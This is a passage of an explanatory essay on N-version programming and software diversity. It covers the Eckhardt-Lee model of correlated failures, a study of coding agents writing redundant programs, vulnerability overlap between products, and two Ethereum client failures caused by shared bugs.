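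A larger experiment, led by David Eckhardt of NASA, supported Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes 20 versions of one program, written by students at four universities. Redundancy still reduced failures thirtyfold, from 0.6 percent of inputs for the average version to 0.02 percent for the average group of three. All of these experiments used students, and nobody had comparable data on professionals.

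Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that nobody should assume it when lives depend on the result. US regulators expect critical systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take 114,000 years. Assuming independence would cut the testing to a few years, because engineers could show that each of two versions fails less than once in about 32,000 hours and multiply the two rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify this assumption at such low failure rates. Checking it would mean measuring how often both versions fail together, which takes as long as the test that the assumption was supposed to avoid.

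### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, had already explained how programs can fail together even if the people who write them never communicate. Among all the people who might write a given program, θ(x) is the proportion whose version fails on input x. θ is close to 0 for an easy input and larger for a hard one.

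Now choose two of these programmers at random. Both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other. Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real program. Otherwise it is positive, so two randomly chosen versions fail together more often than independent programs would.

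For example, suppose that 99 percent of inputs are easy enough for everyone, and that a tenth of programmers get the remaining 1 percent wrong:

| | Easy inputs (99%) | Hard inputs (1%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one program fails, θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance that two programs both fail, θ² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The variance adds 0.000099, which makes joint failure 100 times as likely. The correlation ρ from the first section is about 0.1 for these two programs. A vote among three such programs fails on 0.028 percent of inputs, so it is only 3.6 times as reliable as a single program, compared with more than 300 times if the failures were independent.

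Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case in which the average version failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17. Adding versions can also make failure more likely on some inputs. If 60 percent of programmers get an input wrong, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, while a majority vote among three fails with probability 0.648, because the majority is usually wrong.

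The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can fail together less often. Two of the 1986 programs might have no failures in common. A project can also try to reduce the overlap by having teams work in deliberately different ways, so that each finds different inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to this case in 1989. If, in the example above, one method caused trouble on half of the hard inputs and another method on the other half, each program could fail as often as before, yet the two would never fail together.

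The model also assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker will choose an input that makes as many programs as possible fail, so the average over inputs is a poor guide to the risk from attacks. However, an input that crashes two programs won't necessarily let an attacker take control of both, since that usually depends on how each program arranges its memory.

### Versions written by AI

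In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They tested 23 combinations of coding agent and model, using five agents that included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each combination write the missile program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required file.

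On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes, compared with six of the 27 programs in 1986. The worst failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. This comparison understates the problem, because the worst program raised the expected number. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, when about five would be expected if they failed independently.

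Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0) contains all three points. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but these programs answered that they did not. Geometry also caused many of the students' shared failures in 1986, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest if the same inputs are hard for people and for AI.

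Changing the agent made little difference. Among the programs that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent. Pairs written in different programming languages often failed on the same inputs too. This could be because models from different companies probably learned from much of the same text. Some other failures came from the specification, which doesn't specify how to compare certain angles. It allows two readings that are both correct in exact arithmetic, but its rounding rule makes them give different answers in very close cases.

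Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They see this as strong evidence for N-version programming with AI. But the worst program accounted for 56 percent of all the failures, and almost any group could outvote it. The 5,452 groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each because at least two programs in each group failed on the same inputs, so voting gave them almost no benefit.

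All 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests had no failures, so someone who chose one of them would have done better than someone who chose three programs at random. But it took a million tests to find that out. Shape of Code suggested that AI-written programs may not need to become as reliable as compilers, as long as vendors keep their models' mistakes uncorrelated. In this experiment, using different vendors was not enough to prevent correlated mistakes.

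### Products already on the market

The students and AI agents all worked from one short document. Companies that sell competing products have different customers, different histories and often different specifications, so their mistakes may overlap less. Their products also already exist, which removes much of the cost. Regehr made this point about C compilers, dozens of which were written independently.

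Miguel Garcia and colleagues searched 18 years of data in the US government's National Vulnerability Database for vulnerabilities shared between 11 operating systems. They were interested in servers that an attacker can reach only over a network, so they excluded flaws in applications and flaws that require access to the machine itself. More than half of the 55 possible pairs of systems had at most one remaining vulnerability in common. Baudry and Monperrus cite the work as evidence that using different operating systems helps a service survive a break-in.

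The overlaps were larger within families, such as successive versions of Windows, which share code and are not independent implementations. The method can count a shared flaw only if the database lists every product that contains it, but the first entry for the libwebp flaw named only Chrome. It also misses flaws that nobody has found.

Studies of other products had similar results. Ilir Gashi and colleagues checked whether known bugs in each of four database servers also affected the other three. Very few affected two servers, and none affected more than two. Baudry and Monperrus describe a system that sent a university website's requests to three different web servers on three operating systems and treated any disagreement as a sign of attack. It raised few false alarms across 800,000 real requests. They also describe a service that checked suspicious files with several antivirus programs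 at once. It detected 98 percent of 7,220 malicious files and did better than a single antivirus program in 35 percent of cases.

### When a second version makes a network weaker

Even programs with no flaws in common can leave a network worse off. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack on a company with 2,003 computers, made up of three servers and ten groups of 200 office machines. Each office machine ran a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor, on top of libraries and an operating system. The attacker broke into some machines from outside, tried to take over their operating systems, and then moved on to other machines that the compromised ones could communicate with.

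In one test, Chen and colleagues gave every computer an operating system with a 0.2 chance of being vulnerable, and the attacker eventually compromised 36.94 percent of the applications. When they gave about half of the computers a second operating system with a 0.4 chance, the figure rose to 45.08 percent. Adding a safer browser to a network that used a weaker one cut the compromised share slightly, from 40.76 to 38.93 percent.

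These results fit the first section's model, because a second system that is twice as likely to be vulnerable raises the average loss. In the simulation, the damage was also greater because taking over an operating system gives the attacker every application on the machine.

When ten versions of each program were all equally good, the damage depended on how many flaws the attacker could exploit. An attacker who could exploit every flaw did about as much damage as in a monoculture, but needed about ten times as many exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of flaws). For an attacker with only two exploits per program, adding versions reduced the damage only once there were more than ten, and with diminishing returns. Each version had a 0.2 chance of a flaw, so ten versions contained two flaws on average, and the attacker could use both.

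In a monoculture, the damage also rose in sudden jumps as the attacker gained exploits, whereas with ten versions it rose smoothly.

Improving the software reduced damage more than diversifying it. When Chen and colleagues halved the chance of a flaw and used ten versions at every level, the compromised share of applications was 39 percent lower than in the original monoculture. But ten versions of the worse software suffered 1.5 times as much damage as a monoculture of the better software. On a fixed budget, it therefore matters whether paying for several versions will make each one worse. Chen and colleagues generated the network's structure from rough assumptions, such as a 5 percent chance that one piece of software uses another, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages.

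### Ethereum's deliberate diversity

Ethereum is a public network that keeps a shared record of payments and other transactions in its own currency, ether (ETH). Its developers publish a specification and encourage separate teams to implement it. Anyone who helps run the network needs two programs, called clients. An execution client processes the transactions, and a consensus client takes part in the voting that decides which transactions enter the record. Lighthouse, Prysm, Teku and Nimbus are consensus clients, each written by a different team in a different programming language.

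The voters, called validators, lock up ether as a deposit and vote once per epoch (6.4 minutes). If validators with at least two thirds of the deposits agree, the network finalizes the record up to that point, and nobody can then reverse it without a huge loss of deposits.

If a client that runs more than a third of the validators crashes, the others can't reach the two thirds needed for finalization. New transactions still enter the record, but exchanges and other businesses can't treat them as permanent. If this lasts for more than four epochs, the network starts reducing the missing validators' deposits until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining total.

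An Ethereum client is far more dangerous when more than two thirds of validators use it. Basis Desk's *Why Client Diversity Matters in Ethereum Staking* (2026) explains that a bug could make such a client accept an invalid block of transactions and finalize the wrong record by itself. Its users couldn't then simply return to the correct record, because the network punishes validators who vote for conflicting versions. If validators with a share s of all deposits are punished at about the same time, each loses roughly 3s of its deposit, which is about 3 percent when s is 1 percent and the whole deposit when s is a third or more. The larger penalty for failing together gives people a reason to avoid the most popular client.

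#### The Prysm failure of December 2025

Ethereum activated an upgrade called Fusaka on 3 December 2025, and about five hours later the Prysm client began to fail. According to Prysm's *Mainnet Postmortems*, its nodes (the computers running the client) had received votes from machines that were probably out of step with the network. The votes referred to an old state of the record, and Prysm kept rebuilding that state to check them. This took so much computing that nearly all of its nodes ran out of resources.

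The trouble lasted 42 epochs, about four and a half hours. In that time, 248 of the 1,344 expected blocks were missing, and voting participation fell as low as 75 percent. Validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards, worth more than $1 million, as BeInCrypto's *Prysm Bug Cost Ethereum Validators Over $1 Million After Fusaka Upgrade* (2025) reported. Operators could fix the problem by restarting Prysm with a different setting, without waiting for a new version, according to *Post Fusaka issues summary*.

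Participation never fell below two thirds, so the network kept finalizing. Patrick, in *What broke Ethereum’s Fusaka upgrade?*, credits client diversity and the quick fixes. The other consensus clients stayed up while connected to the same network, as independent implementations are supposed to do. The margin was only about eight percentage points, however, and it depended on which client had the bug. These were the approximate shares of consensus nodes that the research group Miga Labs counted later that month:

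| Client | Share of nodes (%) | Participation left if it failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 51 | 49 |
| Prysm | 19 | 81 |
| Teku | 14 | 86 |
| Nimbus | 9 | 91 |

The last column assumes that votes are distributed like nodes, which is only roughly true because one node can run thousands of validators. Even so, the same bug in Lighthouse would almost certainly have stopped finalization. By the ecological measure from the first section, these shares are as diverse as about three equally popular clients. That is more than the two for browser engines, but not enough to keep every client below a third.

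Fusaka exposed other weaknesses in Prysm. One of the important bugs listed in *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* made Prysm split off from the rest of the network when blocks were missing.

#### The Holesky failure of February 2025

Ethereum's developers try out upgrades on test networks, where the currency has no value. On 24 February 2025 they activated an upgrade called Pectra on one of these, Holesky. People become validators by sending ether to a deposit contract, a program at a fixed address on the network. Pectra changed how the network detects new validators by requiring execution clients to read new deposits from that address themselves.

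Separate teams wrote the execution clients Geth, Nethermind and Besu in three different languages, but all three clients had the wrong address for Holesky in their settings. When an invalid block arrived for which the address mattered, all three accepted it, while two other clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. The three that accepted it together ran most of Holesky, so most validators voted for a record that contained the invalid block.

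The validators on the wrong record risked punishment if they switched, and too few remained on the correct one to finalize it. Holesky did not finalize again until 10 March, two weeks later, whereas the Prysm failure did not interrupt finalization. Nobody lost real money, but the same three clients also ran most of the main network, where a similar mistake could have put real deposits at risk.

Three of the five main execution clients failed on this input, as in the example where 60 percent of programmers are wrong and a vote makes things worse. Keeping each client's share below a third would not have prevented the failure, because with five equal shares the three faulty clients would still have held 60 percent, enough to stop finalization. The teams had written their code separately, but each had to copy in the same facts about Holesky, including this address. Execution clients had never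 needed the address before, so no earlier transaction could have revealed that it was wrong.

Comparing the clients' settings before the upgrade would have shown the difference between the three that were wrong and the two that were right. Fusaka later added a standard command for this purpose, which returns an execution client's current settings and those it will use after the next upgrade.
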